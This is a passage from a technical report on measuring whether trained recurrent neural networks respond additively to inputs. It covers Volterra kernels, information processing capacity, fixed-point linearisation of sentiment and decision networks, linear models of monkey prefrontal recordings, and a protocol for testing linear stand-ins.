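R(a+b) = k₀ + k₁(i)a + k₁(j)b + k₂(i,i)a² + k₂(j,j)b² + 2k₂(i,j)ab

In D = R(a+b) − R(a) − R(b) + R(0), everything cancels except the last term, which leaves

D = 2k₂(i,j)ab.

The second-order kernel is therefore a table of the residuals that the paired-input test would find for every pair of lags. The factor of 2 appears because the double sum contains both (i,j) and (j,i). Some authors count each pair once, including Miller, Vildavski and Norcia (2008) in *Improved Volterra Kernel Methods with Applications to the Visual System*, a tutorial on analysing brain responses to visual stimuli. This makes the kernel twice as large for unequal lags, so D is the kernel times ab.

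The terms k₂(i,i)a² and k₂(j,j)b² drop out of D because they describe how the response to a single pulse curves as the pulse grows. This curvature affects D when both pulses enter the same channel at the same step, since the network then receives one pulse of size a+b and D is 2k₂(i,i)ab.

A second-order analysis can miss interactions. In a tanh network without biases that starts from zero, reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the response, so every even-order kernel is zero. The lowest-order interaction comes from the third-order kernel, with D = 3k₃(i,i,j)a²b + 3k₃(i,j,j)ab². For a single tanh unit that adds its two inputs, both kernel values are −1/3, which gives the small-input formula D ≈ −ab(a+b) from the paired-input test. A ReLU network without biases has no Volterra series around zero input because its response has a kink there.

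To make estimation possible, Miller and colleagues assume that the system has a finite memory and no interactions above a chosen order. Even so, the number of kernel values grows quickly with the order. With 20 lags, there are 210 distinct values at second order, 1,540 at third and 8,855 at fourth. The usual check is to predict the response to new input. If the prediction is poor, the assumed memory was too short, the order was too low, or there was too little data.

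### Lim's theorem for noisy networks

Lim (2021), in *Understanding Recurrent Neural Networks Using Nonequilibrium Response Theory*, proved that a convergent Volterra series exists for a class of recurrent networks in continuous time. In this report's notation, their hidden state follows

dh = [−Γh + φ(Wh + c) + Bx] dt + σ dξ,

where Γ makes activity decay and dξ is random noise. The output is the expected value of a function of the hidden state, averaged over the noise. For weak enough input, this expected output equals a convergent Volterra series, and the series is unique. Each kernel is a correlation function that one can in principle calculate from the network's activity without input. The way such a network combines two weak pulses is therefore already fixed by how it behaves when undisturbed.

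The theorem requires φ and the output function to be analytic (to have convergent Taylor series), so it covers tanh but not ReLU. The noise must reach every direction of the hidden state, and the state must stay in a bounded region. The result describes an average over noise, not a single trial. Its kernels may depend on absolute time as well as lag, because Lim does not assume that the network has settled before the input begins.

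For a trained network, the most serious restriction is that the input must be weak, because the task may drive the units well into saturation. A series expanded around zero input may then converge slowly or not at all. Information processing capacity avoids this problem by averaging over the whole range of inputs the network receives.

### Information processing capacity

This measure comes from reservoir computing, which trains only a network's readout and leaves its recurrent weights fixed, usually at random values. It applies equally to a network with trained recurrent weights. The calculation has four steps.

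1. Drive the network with independent random numbers, for example uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and record the hidden state. Discard the opening stretch, known as the washout, so that the starting state no longer matters. As Wringe, Trefzer and Stepney (2024) explain in *Reservoir Computing Benchmarks*, a washout works because the network has fading memory.
2. Choose a set of target functions of the past inputs. For uniform inputs, these are products of Legendre polynomials, of which the first three are P₁(x) = x, P₂(x) = (3x² − 1)/2 and P₃(x) = (5x³ − 3x)/2. One target might be P₂(x(t−1)) P₁(x(t−4)), which has degree 3. Gaussian inputs call for Hermite polynomials instead.
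3. For each target z, fit the linear readout that best reproduces z from the hidden state. The capacity for z is C(z) = 1 − (smallest mean squared error)/(mean of z²). It is 1 if the readout recovers z perfectly and 0 if it recovers nothing.
4. Add up the capacities of all the targets.

The targets must be orthogonal, meaning that the average product of any two is zero. If they were plain powers of x, a linear network that stores only the input x would seem to compute cubes. For uniform input, x and x³ have a correlation of 0.917, so a readout could recover 84 per cent of the variance of x³. P₃ excludes the part of x³ that is correlated with x, so the same network has zero capacity for P₃.

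Orthogonality also limits the total capacity of all the targets to N, the number of units. The activity of N units can always be re-expressed as N uncorrelated variables, each with a variance of 1. Each variable's variance can be split among the targets in any proportion, but the shares cannot sum to more than 1. If the network has fading memory and no unit's activity is a weighted sum of the others', the capacities of a complete set of targets sum to N, and the targets together account for all the variance in the hidden state.

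The targets fall into three groups, and their difference is central to any claim about additivity:

- Degree-one targets, such as x(t−3), measure linear memory.
- Powers of one past input, such as P₂(x(t−3)), measure nonlinear processing of that input alone.
- Products of different past inputs, such as x(t−1)x(t−3), measure interactions across time.

Only the third group corresponds to a residual between pulses at different steps. A network that sums the squares of its inputs has nonlinear capacity, but two pulses at different steps always give D = 0. Published graphs usually sort capacity by degree, which mixes powers with products. At degree 2 with 20 lags, there are 20 powers and 190 products. If a network has several input channels, products of inputs from different channels are another kind of interaction, even when the inputs arrive at the same step.

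The symmetry that removes even-order kernels also removes even-degree capacity. In *A refined information processing capacity metric allows an in-depth analysis of memory*, Schulte to Brinke, Dick and colleagues (2023) measured a random tanh network with 50 units and found capacity only at odd degrees. Such a network does not supply the product of two past inputs to a linear readout, but it can supply a degree-3 interaction such as P₂(x(t−1)) P₁(x(t−2)).

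### What a readout could extract and what the output uses

Suppose a readout has access to two variables, the sum s = x(t) + x(t−1) of two uniform inputs and its square, s² = x(t)² + x(t−1)² + 2x(t)x(t−1). The variance of s² is 28/45, with 4/45 from each squared input and 20/45 from the product. The capacity for the product is therefore 20/28, or 0.714. Let the trained output be y = s + 0.5s². The table gives the capacity of the two variables for each target and the share of the variance of y that the target accounts for.

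| Target | Kind | Capacity | Share of the output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x(t) | linear | 0.500 | 0.405 |
| x(t−1) | linear | 0.500 | 0.405 |
| P₂(x(t)) | power | 0.143 | 0.027 |
| P₂(x(t−1)) | power | 0.143 | 0.027 |
| x(t)x(t−1) | product | 0.714 | 0.135 |
| Total | | 2 | 1 |

The capacities add up to 2, the number of variables. Interactions account for more than a third of this total but only 13.5 per cent of the output. If training had set the weight on s² to zero, the output would be s alone, which is additive, but the capacities would be the same because they depend on the variables and not on the trained readout.

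Capacity also does not depend on how strongly an interaction affects a variable. For example, suppose one unit carries x(t) and another carries x(t) + 0.001x(t)x(t−1). Subtracting the first from the second and multiplying by 1,000 recovers the product exactly, so the product's capacity is 1. Yet two pulses of size 1 give a residual of only 0.001 in the second unit, and a small amount of noise would make the product unrecoverable. A large capacity for products therefore does not imply a large D. A capacity of zero is more informative because it means that no linear readout can use that product.

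Projecting the network's output y onto the same targets shows which of them the output uses. The share for each target z, scaled to a variance of 1, is the square of the average of zy over the run, divided by the variance of y. The last column of the table lists these shares. The shares for all products of different inputs sum to the fraction of the output's variance that comes from interactions across time. If the linear shares alone sum to 1, the output obeys the superposition principle over the range of inputs tested, apart from its baseline. If reaching 1 also requires powers but not products, the responses to pulses at different steps add, but the response to each pulse is not proportional to its size.

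*Disentangling Memory and Nonlinearity in Time-Multiplexed Optical Reservoir Computing* (Koch, Javaloyes and colleagues, 2026) reports a related analysis of a simulated optical network. Light circulates in a linear cavity, and a detector squares its amplitude, so all the nonlinearity lies at the output. Koch and colleagues could therefore write the trained output as an explicit polynomial and compare its terms with those in the equations that generated the task, which was to predict one of two chaotic systems one step ahead. In some cases the two polynomials nearly matched. In others the network lacked the target's higher-degree terms and compensated by combining several earlier inputs, much as numerical methods use past values to improve a prediction. This worked only if the detector supplied a minimum degree of nonlinearity. The terms in a task's equations therefore don't reliably predict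 the terms in a successful network's output.

Independent random numbers also differ from the input of most tasks, in which successive values are related, so the shares measured in a trained network with random input may change on task input. In the random tanh network, however, Schulte to Brinke and colleagues found that capacity was a fair guide to performance. As they strengthened the input, the highest degree with measurable capacity rose, and so did accuracy on the exclusive-or task of reporting whether two binary inputs differ.

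### The effect of input scale, encoding and the number of units

Schulte to Brinke and colleagues held the total capacity of their 50-unit network near 50 while varying the input strength. With weak input, almost all the capacity was linear and extended over long lags. With strong input, much of it moved to higher degrees and shorter lags, because tanh saturates.

Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025), in *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks*, proved that the size of the input can determine whether a network of N units has a linear memory capacity of N or 1. Linear memory capacity is the sum of the degree-one capacities. The network has random weights, with every input weight non-zero and the recurrent weights small enough for activity to die away. Its activation function is exactly linear for small values and exactly −1 or 1 for large ones. The input at each step is +σ or −σ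 with equal probability. If σ is below a certain threshold, every unit stays in the linear range and the memory capacity is N. If σ is above a second threshold, the current input outweighs the network's stored activity and sets each unit to −1 or 1 according to the input's sign, so the memory capacity is 1. Simulations with other values of σ gave capacities in between.

Ballarin and colleagues conclude that linear memory capacity has no practical value, since the same network can get almost any score depending on the input scale. This is a convincing objection to using it to rank architectures, unless the ranking fixes the input scale and justifies the choice. The objection is weaker for tests of a particular trained network, because the task sets the scale. D also depends on input amplitude, so both measurements need to use the input strengths that the network receives in its task.

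Their extreme case also shows that a network can lose linear memory without gaining nonlinear processing. When every unit copies the sign of the current input, the network has only one independent variable, so its total capacity is also 1. For Schulte to Brinke and colleagues, the total stayed near 50 because the inputs covered a continuous range and the units remained distinct.

A nonlinear input encoding can also inflate the measured capacity. Schulte to Brinke and colleagues studied a network of spiking neurons in which the input's value determined which neurons received it. This encoding is itself a nonlinear function of the input. The measured capacity reached 686 out of a possible 1,000, but only about 2.5 per cent of the maximum was left after they subtracted everything the network could have obtained by storing its encoded input. The corrected figure is a lower limit, because the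 subtraction also removes some of the network's own processing. For a trained network with a nonlinear input layer, the simplest precaution is to calculate the capacity of that layer's output first.

The result also depends on how many units the readout uses. Takasu and Aoyagi (2025), in *Neuronal correlations shape the scaling behavior of memory capacity*, simulated random networks of 1,000 units and varied how many of them the readout used. Linear memory grew as the readout used more units. As this growth slowed, degree-3 capacity began to rise, followed by higher odd degrees in turn.

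Takasu and Aoyagi traced the slowing of linear memory to correlations between units. Because all units receive the same input, their activities are slightly correlated, so some of the information each additional unit provides is already available to the readout. In theory, memory would grow in proportion to the number of units without these correlations. In the networks analysed, the correlations were only of order 1/√N, but their combined effect was large. They suspect that correlations also govern the order in which higher degrees appear, but could not derive this. An experimenter who records a few units from a large network may therefore find almost only linear memory, even though many interactions can be read out from the whole population. The residual D of each recorded unit does not depend on how many others are recorded.

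### Estimating capacity from a finite run

With a finite run, a readout can always fit a target slightly by chance. If N units are fitted to an unrelated target over T steps, the expected capacity is about N/T instead of zero. For 50 units and 200,000 steps this is only 0.00025 per target, but the error adds up over many targets. The number of targets of degree d with lags up to m is the binomial coefficient (m+d−1 choose d), which is 20,030,010 for degree 10 and 20 lags. Chance alone would then contribute about 5,000 to a total capacity that cannot exceed 50.

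The standard remedy is to set small capacities to zero. Benavoli, Binder and Chen (2026), in *Efficiently and Reliably Measuring Information Processing Capacity in Dynamical Systems via Kernels*, showed that the threshold is hard to choose. They made the problem difficult by feeding a 50-unit tanh network the ninth power of a rescaled input. With a lenient threshold, the estimated total rose above the theoretical limit of 50. A stricter threshold prevented this but also discarded real capacity. At the edge of instability, where they expected a total near 50, the estimate was 35. Part of the shortfall came from leaving out targets, since they had to stop at degree 10 and shorten the lags from 30 at low degrees to 10 at the highest.

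Their own method, published in October 2026, avoids listing the targets. It builds a matrix K that compares the input history at every step with the history at every other step. Each entry is a product, over lags, of a function known as a kernel (unrelated to a Volterra kernel), and mathematically it equals a weighted sum over all Legendre targets of every degree. A second matrix, Π, projects any target onto the recorded hidden states. The trace of ΠK, divided by the number of steps, then converges to

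Σ λ(z) C(z),

where λ(z) is the weight of target z. For one lag and degree d, the weight is ρᵈ/(2d+1), and the weights of different lags multiply. Benavoli and colleagues set ρ to 0.95.

The result is a weighted total, not a count of functions. A linear target has a weight of 0.317, a product of two inputs 0.100, and a degree-50 power of one input only 0.00076. For 50 units and 30 lags, the weights lower the upper limit from 50 to 13.11. The weights must decrease for the infinite sum to converge, but they also favor simple functions, so a network with many high-degree interactions will score low.

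Finite runs also bias this estimate upwards. In a constructed example with three known functions, the exact answer was 0.554, but the basic formula gave 0.829 after 10,000 steps and 0.556 after 800,000. Most of the error comes from comparing each step with itself. Leaving out these comparisons, which lie on the diagonal of the matrix, and adjusting the divisor removes the bias, and the estimate was then nearly exact at 10,000 steps. Shuffling the input relative to the recorded states and repeating the calculation shows what chance alone produces. A similar shuffle tests whether two networks differ in capacity, using one test instead of millions. For 200,000 steps, the kernel calculation took 280 seconds and the standard one took 2,750, though the computation the kernel method needs grows with the square of the number of steps.

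Benavoli and colleagues separate linear from nonlinear capacity, but their nonlinear capacity includes both powers of single inputs and products of different inputs. A small change to the kernel would separate these too. Adding the one-lag kernels, each without its constant term, instead of multiplying them gives a kernel that covers all linear targets and all powers but no products. Subtracting the capacity measured with this kernel from the total capacity leaves the part due to interactions across time. The separation matters in the example, where the three functions are a linear term, a power of one input and a product of two inputs. The nonlinear part of the total is 0.238, of which 0.181 comes from the power and only 0.057 from the product.

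### Networks without fading memory

The capacity measure relies on the recent input determining the hidden state. In a chaotic network, two runs with the same input drift apart if they start from slightly different states, so no function of the input can fully account for the activity. Takasu and Aoyagi found that in a stable network without noise, the total capacity over degrees 1 to 9 almost equalled the number of readout units. The total fell far short of that number in a chaotic network and in a stable network with independent noise in each unit. In spiking networks, Schulte to Brinke and colleagues measured higher capacities when they froze the background noise than when it kept changing.

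A low total therefore does not identify its cause, which may be chaos, noise, units that duplicate one another, or targets beyond the chosen degree and lag. A high total can also be misleading if the network has several attractors. A run that stays near one attractor may reach the full total even though a run from another starting state would have different kernels.

The experimenter can distinguish some of these cases by running two copies of the network from different starting states with the same input and noise. If the hidden states converge during the washout, something other than the starting state must cause any shortfall. If they stay apart, neither the capacities nor a single set of Volterra kernels can describe the network completely. The paired-input test still applies because it starts all four runs from the same state, but the experimenter has to repeat it for each starting state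 that the task produces.

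## How well a linear model can stand in for the trained network

Researchers often summarise a trained recurrent network with a linear model, because linear models are much easier to analyse. If one linear model predicted all of a network's responses, the network would be additive, since the residual D of a linear model is always zero. Most published linear models support a weaker conclusion, because they describe the network only near one state, under one task condition, or one step ahead.

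### Linearising around fixed points

The standard method comes from Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*. It begins with a search for fixed points, states that the network maps to themselves under constant input. If F(h, x) is the network's update, the search holds x constant and minimises

q(h) = ½ |F(h, x) − h|²

over all states h. This is half the squared distance that the state moves in one step, so it is zero only at a fixed point. The search runs many times, starting from states that the network visits during its task. It finds unstable fixed points as well as the stable ones in which the network would settle by itself. It also finds slow points, where q is small but not zero and the state drifts. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) reports that networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points.

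Near a fixed point h* found with zero input, the network approximately follows

Δh(t+1) = J Δh(t) + K x(t),

where Δh is the displacement from h*. The matrix J is the Jacobian, which contains the derivatives of the update with respect to the state, and K contains the derivatives with respect to the input. For the standard network, J = GW and K = GB, where G is a diagonal matrix of the units' slopes φ′ at h*. This is a linear recurrent network, with J in place of W and K in place of B.

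Sussillo and Barak require the linear term to be larger than both the drift at h* and the quadratic term that the linear approximation leaves out. At a fixed point the drift is zero, so both conditions hold for small enough displacements. In a 200-unit network that they trained to produce sine waves, the linear term was at least twice the quadratic one, and the linearised networks predicted the frequency of the oscillations accurately. A factor of two is a loose margin for a test of additivity, because products of two inputs first appear in the quadratic term.

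### Reading memory and input selection from the eigenvectors

An eigenvector of J is a pattern of activity that J only rescales, by a factor λ called the eigenvalue. Each eigenvalue has a right eigenvector r and a left eigenvector ℓ, which generally point in different directions. In the linearised network, an input x that arrived k steps before the latest one contributes

Σ λᵏ (ℓ · Kx) r, summed over all the eigenvalues.

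The factor ℓ · Kx measures how much of the input enters a given pattern, and it is zero if the input's effect is at right angles to ℓ. The left eigenvector ℓ therefore determines which inputs affect the pattern, the eigenvalue λ determines how long the effect lasts, and r is the direction in which it appears. The effect decays with a time constant of 1/|ln|λ|| steps, which is about 100 steps for λ = 0.99 and 1,000 for λ = 0.999.

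The same network can also be linearised in terms of each unit's total input instead of its activity. Pagan, Valente and colleagues (2023), in *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks (RNNs)*, showed that the recurrent matrix is then WG instead of GW and the input matrix is B instead of GB. The two versions describe the same trajectories, since multiplying the total-input version by G gives the activity version. But a constant context signal that changes the units' slopes will change GB but not B, so a researcher looking for context-dependent input effects will see them only in the activity version.

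### The line attractor in sentiment networks

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied the method to networks that read a review word by word and classify it as positive or negative. They trained four architectures on three sets of reviews and found about 500 approximate fixed points in each network. In nearly every case the points lay along a curve roughly aligned with the readout. Positive words pushed the state towards one end of this line attractor and negative words towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it.

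In a long short-term memory network (LSTM) trained on Yelp reviews, which average about 175 words, the slowest pattern had a time constant of around 1,000 words and the next two around 100. By the end of an average review, the slowest pattern would retain 84 per cent of the first word's effect, and the next two would each retain 17 per cent. The network appeared to be counting positive and negative words, which is an additive computation. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, later found the same kind of counting with more than two classes. With three classes, the fixed points filled a triangle, and a given word moved the state by a similar amount wherever the state was in the triangle.

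Maheswaranathan and colleagues then tested the linear approximation by comparing the LSTM's next state, at each step of a review, with the state predicted by linearising around the nearest fixed point. The error was around 10 per cent. When they ran the linear dynamics for many steps without correction, the errors accumulated and the trajectories diverged. They concluded that a single linearised version, which classified reviews much less accurately, could not replace the network.

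The 10 per cent error is relative to the length of the whole state vector. If the state has a length of 10 and a word moves it by 0.5, the error is twice the word's effect. A line attractor also preserves errors for the same reason it preserves evidence. If each step adds an error of e along a pattern with λ = 1, the total after 175 steps is 175e, whereas with λ = 0.9 it never exceeds 10e.

### Why local linearity does not imply additivity

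Even a one-step error of zero would not make the network additive. Suppose a single unit follows

h(t+1) = h(t) + (1 − h(t)²) x(t).

Without input, every state is a fixed point, so the unit has a perfect line attractor. From any given state, the next state is exactly linear in the input, so a linearisation at that state makes no error. But earlier inputs determine the state, and the state determines how the next input acts, so the effects of successive inputs do not add. A pulse of 0.5 moves the unit from 0 to 0.5, and a second pulse of 0.5 moves it only to 0.875. Either pulse alone leaves it at 0.5, so D is −0.125, or 14 per cent of the combined response. Ten pulses of 0.2 bring it to 0.98, not 2. The one-step test does not detect this non-additivity because it restarts from the true state at every step and uses the linearisation at that state.

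Sussillo and Barak's piecewise-linear replacement for a whole network has the same property. They trained a network of 100 units to output the average of the last two pulses, which arrived at random times. They then replaced the network's dynamics at each moment with the linearisation at the nearest of 2,000 slow points. After a new pulse, the mean squared error was 0.0067 for the value of that pulse and 0.074 for the value of the one before it. The task cannot be additive, however small these errors are. If the memory starts at zero, a pulse of size a contributes a/2 to the output when it comes alone and nothing when two more pulses follow it, so D is −a/2.

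Maheswaranathan and colleagues also trained a linear model directly on the reviews, and it was only about 3 per cent less accurate than the LSTM. They inferred that the linearised LSTM did badly because of errors in the approximation, not because a linear model cannot do the task. Two linear models of the same system can differ widely. If the response is x³, for example, linearising at zero gives a slope of 0, while a least-squares fit to inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1 gives 0.6, and doubling the range of inputs raises it to 2.4. *Linear System Identification in a Nonlinear Setting* (2018) shows that such fits can be useful even when the nonlinear distortions are large, but that the usual uncertainty bounds on them are unreliable. A good linear fit does not show that the system is linear, and the accuracy of a separately trained linear model is stronger evidence about the reviews than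 about the LSTM.

The LSTM's small advantage was compatible with interactions between words. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, found such interactions in a different architecture, the gated recurrent unit (GRU). In an artificial language where "good" counts +1, "not good" counts −1 and "not" alone counts 0, the trained network has to produce D = −2 for "not good". "Extremely good" counts +2, so D is +1 for that pair. In the network trained on real reviews, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed K, the effect of the next input. Words such as "not", "never" and "very" changed it most. These words pushed the state off the line attractor, and their influence faded within a few words.

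Two directions of activity accounted for 96.2 per cent of the variance in these deflections, but they lay outside the two directions in which the network's activity varied most. A linear model could therefore omit them with almost no loss in the share of total variance it explains. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed these directions from the state at every step, the network lost its sensitivity to modifiers but continued to add up positive and negative words.

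The interactions had a simple form, since adding three terms that multiply the state by the input reproduced 98 per cent of the variation in K across modifier words. A fully additive model, with one fixed weight per word, classified 93.57 per cent of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 95.84 per cent for the GRU. Adding modifier effects, including extra emphasis at the beginning and end of a review, raised the additive model to 95.63 per cent, closing about 90 per cent of the gap. A standard recurrent network without gates scored only 92.96 per cent. Although its units were nonlinear, its responses to these modifier pairs were close to additive, and "not" hardly changed its response to "awesome".

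### Networks with several separate fixed points

Some networks have two or more isolated fixed points under constant input, and no linear model can adequately stand in for them. With constant input, a linear model has the form z(t+1) = Az(t) + b. If p and q are two fixed points of this model, every point on the line through them is also fixed, because A(p + s(q − p)) + b = p + s(q − p) for any number s. A linear model can therefore have only no fixed points, one, or a continuum of them.

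Trained networks often have several fixed points. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to store three bits, each set to +1 or −1 by the latest pulse on its own input. They found eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of bits, with unstable ones in between. A bit that starts at −1 stays there without a pulse and moves to +1 after either of two positive pulses or both. D is therefore 1 − 1 − 1 + (−1) = −2, although the network is nearly linear around each stored state.

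Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, simulated a decision process with two stable states, disturbed it at random times, and fitted linear and nonlinear models to it. The linear model merged the two states into one fixed point, and only the nonlinear model reproduced trajectories on both sides of the boundary between them. Without the disturbances, even a nonlinear model failed to recover the transitions between the two states.

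Slow points that look like a line attractor can turn out to lie on a curve with only a few fixed points. In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) re-examined a 100-unit network that chooses between two answers using one of two sensory signals, selected by a context cue. Earlier work had described the network's slow points as a line attractor. With the sensory signals off, they found a curve with only one stable fixed point, near the network's starting state. With the signals on, the curve had two stable fixed points and an unstable one between them. A degree-five polynomial in one variable reproduced the network's decisions. The sensory signal acted mainly by moving the boundary between the two outcomes. One weak signal directly pushed the network towards the wrong answer, but the network still reached the right one.

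They also object that linearisation is valid only around true fixed points, not slow points. Sussillo and Barak defend slow points by arguing that the drift is negligible over the duration of a task. This defence is reasonable for predicting a short trial, and can easily be checked by adding up the drift over the trial. But the objection is right when the aim is to decide whether the network has one final state or two, because that depends on where the drift eventually leads.

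### Linear models of monkey prefrontal cortex

That network's context-dependent task comes from experiments on monkeys, where linear models have done very well. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear models to recordings from two monkeys. The animals watched moving coloured dots for 750 milliseconds and reported either the main direction of motion or the main colour, depending on a cue. Motion and colour each had six levels, from strong evidence for one choice to strong evidence for the other, giving 36 combinations in each context. The data were average responses on correct trials, from 727 neurons in one monkey and 574 in the other.

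The model was

x(t) = A x(t−1) + Bₘ uₘ(t) + B꜀ u꜀(t),

where x is a hidden state of 13 to 18 variables, and uₘ and u꜀ are the motion and colour inputs. A fixed linear map converted x into the firing rates. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues did not specify the inputs but estimated them from the data, with one motion input for each level of motion and one colour input for each level of colour. To test a model, they left out one of the 36 combinations, fitted the rest, and predicted the missing one from the inputs it shared with the others.

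They compared four versions, all of which allowed the starting state to differ between contexts.

| What else could differ between contexts | Fit to left-out combinations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Substantially worse |
| The dynamics A | Good |
| The input matrices B | Equally good |
| Both A and B | No better |

For the first monkey, the good models explained 27 per cent of the variance in the unsmoothed responses, which included those of neurons that fired weakly or rarely.

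The clearest result about superposition counts against additivity. A model in which context can only add a shift to the activity, so that a given motion signal has the same effect in both contexts, failed to account for the monkeys' brain activity. If motion moves the decision signal by 1 when it is relevant and by 0 when it is not, the interaction between context and motion is 1, which no sum of separate effects can reproduce. A separate linear model can therefore fit each context even when the whole system is strongly non-additive. *Modeling Neural Activity with Conditionally Linear Dynamical Systems* (Geadah, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) presents a general method of this kind, with dynamics that are linear under any one condition but vary nonlinearly between conditions.

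### Testing for interactions between motion and colour

Soldado-Magraner and colleagues argued that linear dynamics are sufficient within a context because a more flexible model, tensor factor regression, fit the data hardly better. In a linear system, powers of the matrix A determine how an input's effect develops over time. Tensor factor regression replaces these powers with free weights for each delay, so it can fit time courses that no A of the same size could produce. But it still adds the effects of different inputs, as Soldado-Magraner and colleagues state. It corresponds to a Volterra series with a first-order kernel and no second-order kernel.

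The similar fits therefore support linear dynamics over additive models with more complicated time courses. They don't rule out an interaction between motion and colour, because both models would miss it equally. The accurate predictions for left-out combinations are better evidence, since a large interaction would have made them inaccurate. But 73 per cent of the variance remained unexplained, and the comparison cannot show how much of that was due to interactions rather than noise.

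A direct test needs no model. For two levels of motion and two of colour, additivity requires

R(m₁,c₁) − R(m₁,c₂) − R(m₂,c₁) + R(m₂,c₂) = 0.

This is D with other levels in place of "no input", so it works even though the experiment had no condition with zero evidence. A 6-by-6 table contains 25 independent differences of this kind for each neuron and time step, and the split-half check for D applies to them too. Another option is to add a third input to the linear model, proportional to the product of motion and colour strength, and see whether it improves predictions for left-out combinations. Giving every combination its own free term could not be tested this way, because the other 35 combinations would not determine the term for the one left out.

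Using only correct trials makes any such test less sensitive, because on those trials the choice depends only on the relevant signal. A network that jumped to one of two states according to the sign of the motion would produce a table that varies with motion but not with colour, which is perfectly additive. The linear model could also fit the jump, because each level of motion has its own estimated input. Error trials, or a trained network that can be given any input, would allow a stricter test.

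A separate problem is that changing the dynamics and changing the inputs work equally well, although they explain the role of context differently. In the version with changing inputs, the motion signal was only about 38 per cent weaker when irrelevant than when relevant, and the colour signal 22 per cent weaker, with small changes in direction. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* explains that the size of an input change alone is a poor guide to its effect, because the change affects the decision only if it lies along the direction that the recurrent dynamics select.

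Soldado-Magraner and colleagues repeated the analysis on a trained recurrent network whose input weights they knew to be the same in both contexts. The wrong explanation, that context changes the inputs, again fit as well as the correct one, that context changes the dynamics, though it needed many more hidden variables and showed signs of fine-tuning. Goodness of fit therefore could not identify the mechanism. Their simulations suggest that briefly disturbing the activity directly would, because the activity then grows before it decays if context changes the dynamics, but only decays if context changes the inputs.

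### A protocol for linear stand-ins

For a trained network, where the experimenter controls the inputs, a stricter procedure is possible.

1. Set the starting state, input strengths and baseline as in the paired-input test.
2. Run the network on single inputs only, covering every channel and several strengths and arrival times.
3. Fit a linear model to these runs, minimising the error over whole runs instead of single steps. Choose the number of state variables by testing on single inputs left out of the fit.
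4. Give the model the starting state and a combined input, and let it predict the entire response without any correction from the network.
5. Normalise the error in the same way as D, and compare it with the noise floor and with the error on left-out single inputs.
6. Refit the linear model, together with a nonlinear model that has the same number of state variables, to the single inputs and half of the combinations. Compare the two on the other half.

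The linear model must be tested on predictions many steps ahead. *Nonlinear System Identification* (2019), a guide for engineers, explains that linear models can predict a nonlinear system well when given its recent outputs, but are much worse at simulating it from the inputs alone. It also warns that a model that predicts well can become a poor one when the type of input changes, as it does here between single and combined inputs.

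Single inputs need to be tested at several arrival times because a network may treat early inputs differently. The GRU's learned starting state acted like the word "extremely", so words at the beginning of a review counted for more. A linear model with the same weights at every step would make errors unrelated to interactions between words. If responses to single inputs depend on when they arrive, the linear model needs separate weights for each time step.

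The nonlinear model's training data must include some combined inputs. The additive function tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂) and the non-additive function tanh(x₁ + x₂) give identical responses whenever one of the inputs is zero, so it is impossible to tell from single inputs alone which function describes a network.

A natural choice for the nonlinear model is a bilinear one, which adds products of the input and the state to a linear model. With one state variable and one input, it is

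z(t+1) = Az(t) + Bx(t) + N x(t) z(t).

Starting from zero, a pulse a followed one step later by a pulse b leaves a residual of NBab, so N measures the interaction directly. Engineers arrived at such models through the Koopman approach, in which they try to make a nonlinear system linear by tracking nonlinear functions of its state. *Discrete-time polynomial systems with inputs and outputs* (2026) describes a recurring result of that research, which is that an exact model of a system with inputs generally cannot be linear in the input if it tracks finitely many such functions. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) adds that forcing the model to be linear in the input causes a systematic error, which grows with the strength of the nonlinear coupling to the input. The unrolled equations show why, since a model that is linear in both its tracked functions and its input, with a linear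 readout, gives D = 0 however many functions it tracks.

Like linear models, bilinear models cannot have two isolated fixed points under constant input, because they are then linear in the state. For a network that stores discrete choices, a small nonlinear recurrent network is a better comparison, and the training runs should include inputs strong enough to cause switches between stored states.

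If the linear model predicts responses to single inputs well but fails on combinations that the nonlinear model predicts well, the network combines its inputs non-additively. If the linear model already fails on held-out single inputs, it may have too few state variables, or the response to each input may be nonlinear in its strength. Step 6 has to distinguish these cases from an interaction. If the two models perform equally well, that is evidence of additivity only if the nonlinear model could have detected an interaction. Running the same procedure on a network with a known interaction, such as the one that stores three bits, checks whether it could.

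## How recurrent dynamics produce non-additive responses

Several mechanisms can make a recurrent network respond non-additively. They differ in the sign of the residual D, how long it lasts and how it changes with input strength, so a full set of paired-input measurements can narrow down the cause.

### Saturation and thresholds in a single unit

The small-input rule D ≈ φ″(c)ab extends to inputs of any size if we replace φ″, the curvature of the activation function, with its average over the range the two inputs cover. Where φ flattens out, φ″ is negative, and two inputs of the same sign give a negative D. Where φ bends upwards, as it does just above a threshold, D is positive. For example, a ReLU unit with a threshold of 1 gives 0 for an input of 0.6 but 0.2 for two such inputs together. A sigmoid bends upwards at first and then flattens, so D can change from positive to negative as the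 inputs grow. Reversing the sign of one input reverses the sign of ab and usually the sign of D.

Without recurrent connections, this residual exists only while both inputs are driving the unit. With them, it feeds back into the network. For small inputs and smooth units,

D(t+1) ≈ J D(t) + S(t),

where J is the Jacobian along the run without input. The source term S(t) is, for each unit, φ″ times the effect of a on the unit's total input times the effect of b. The residual therefore spreads as if the interaction were an extra input, and it fades at the rates set by the eigenvalues of J. The source remains active as long as the network holds traces of both inputs, which is why D can go on growing after the second pulse has ended. In tanh units without biases, the source comes from the cubic term instead.

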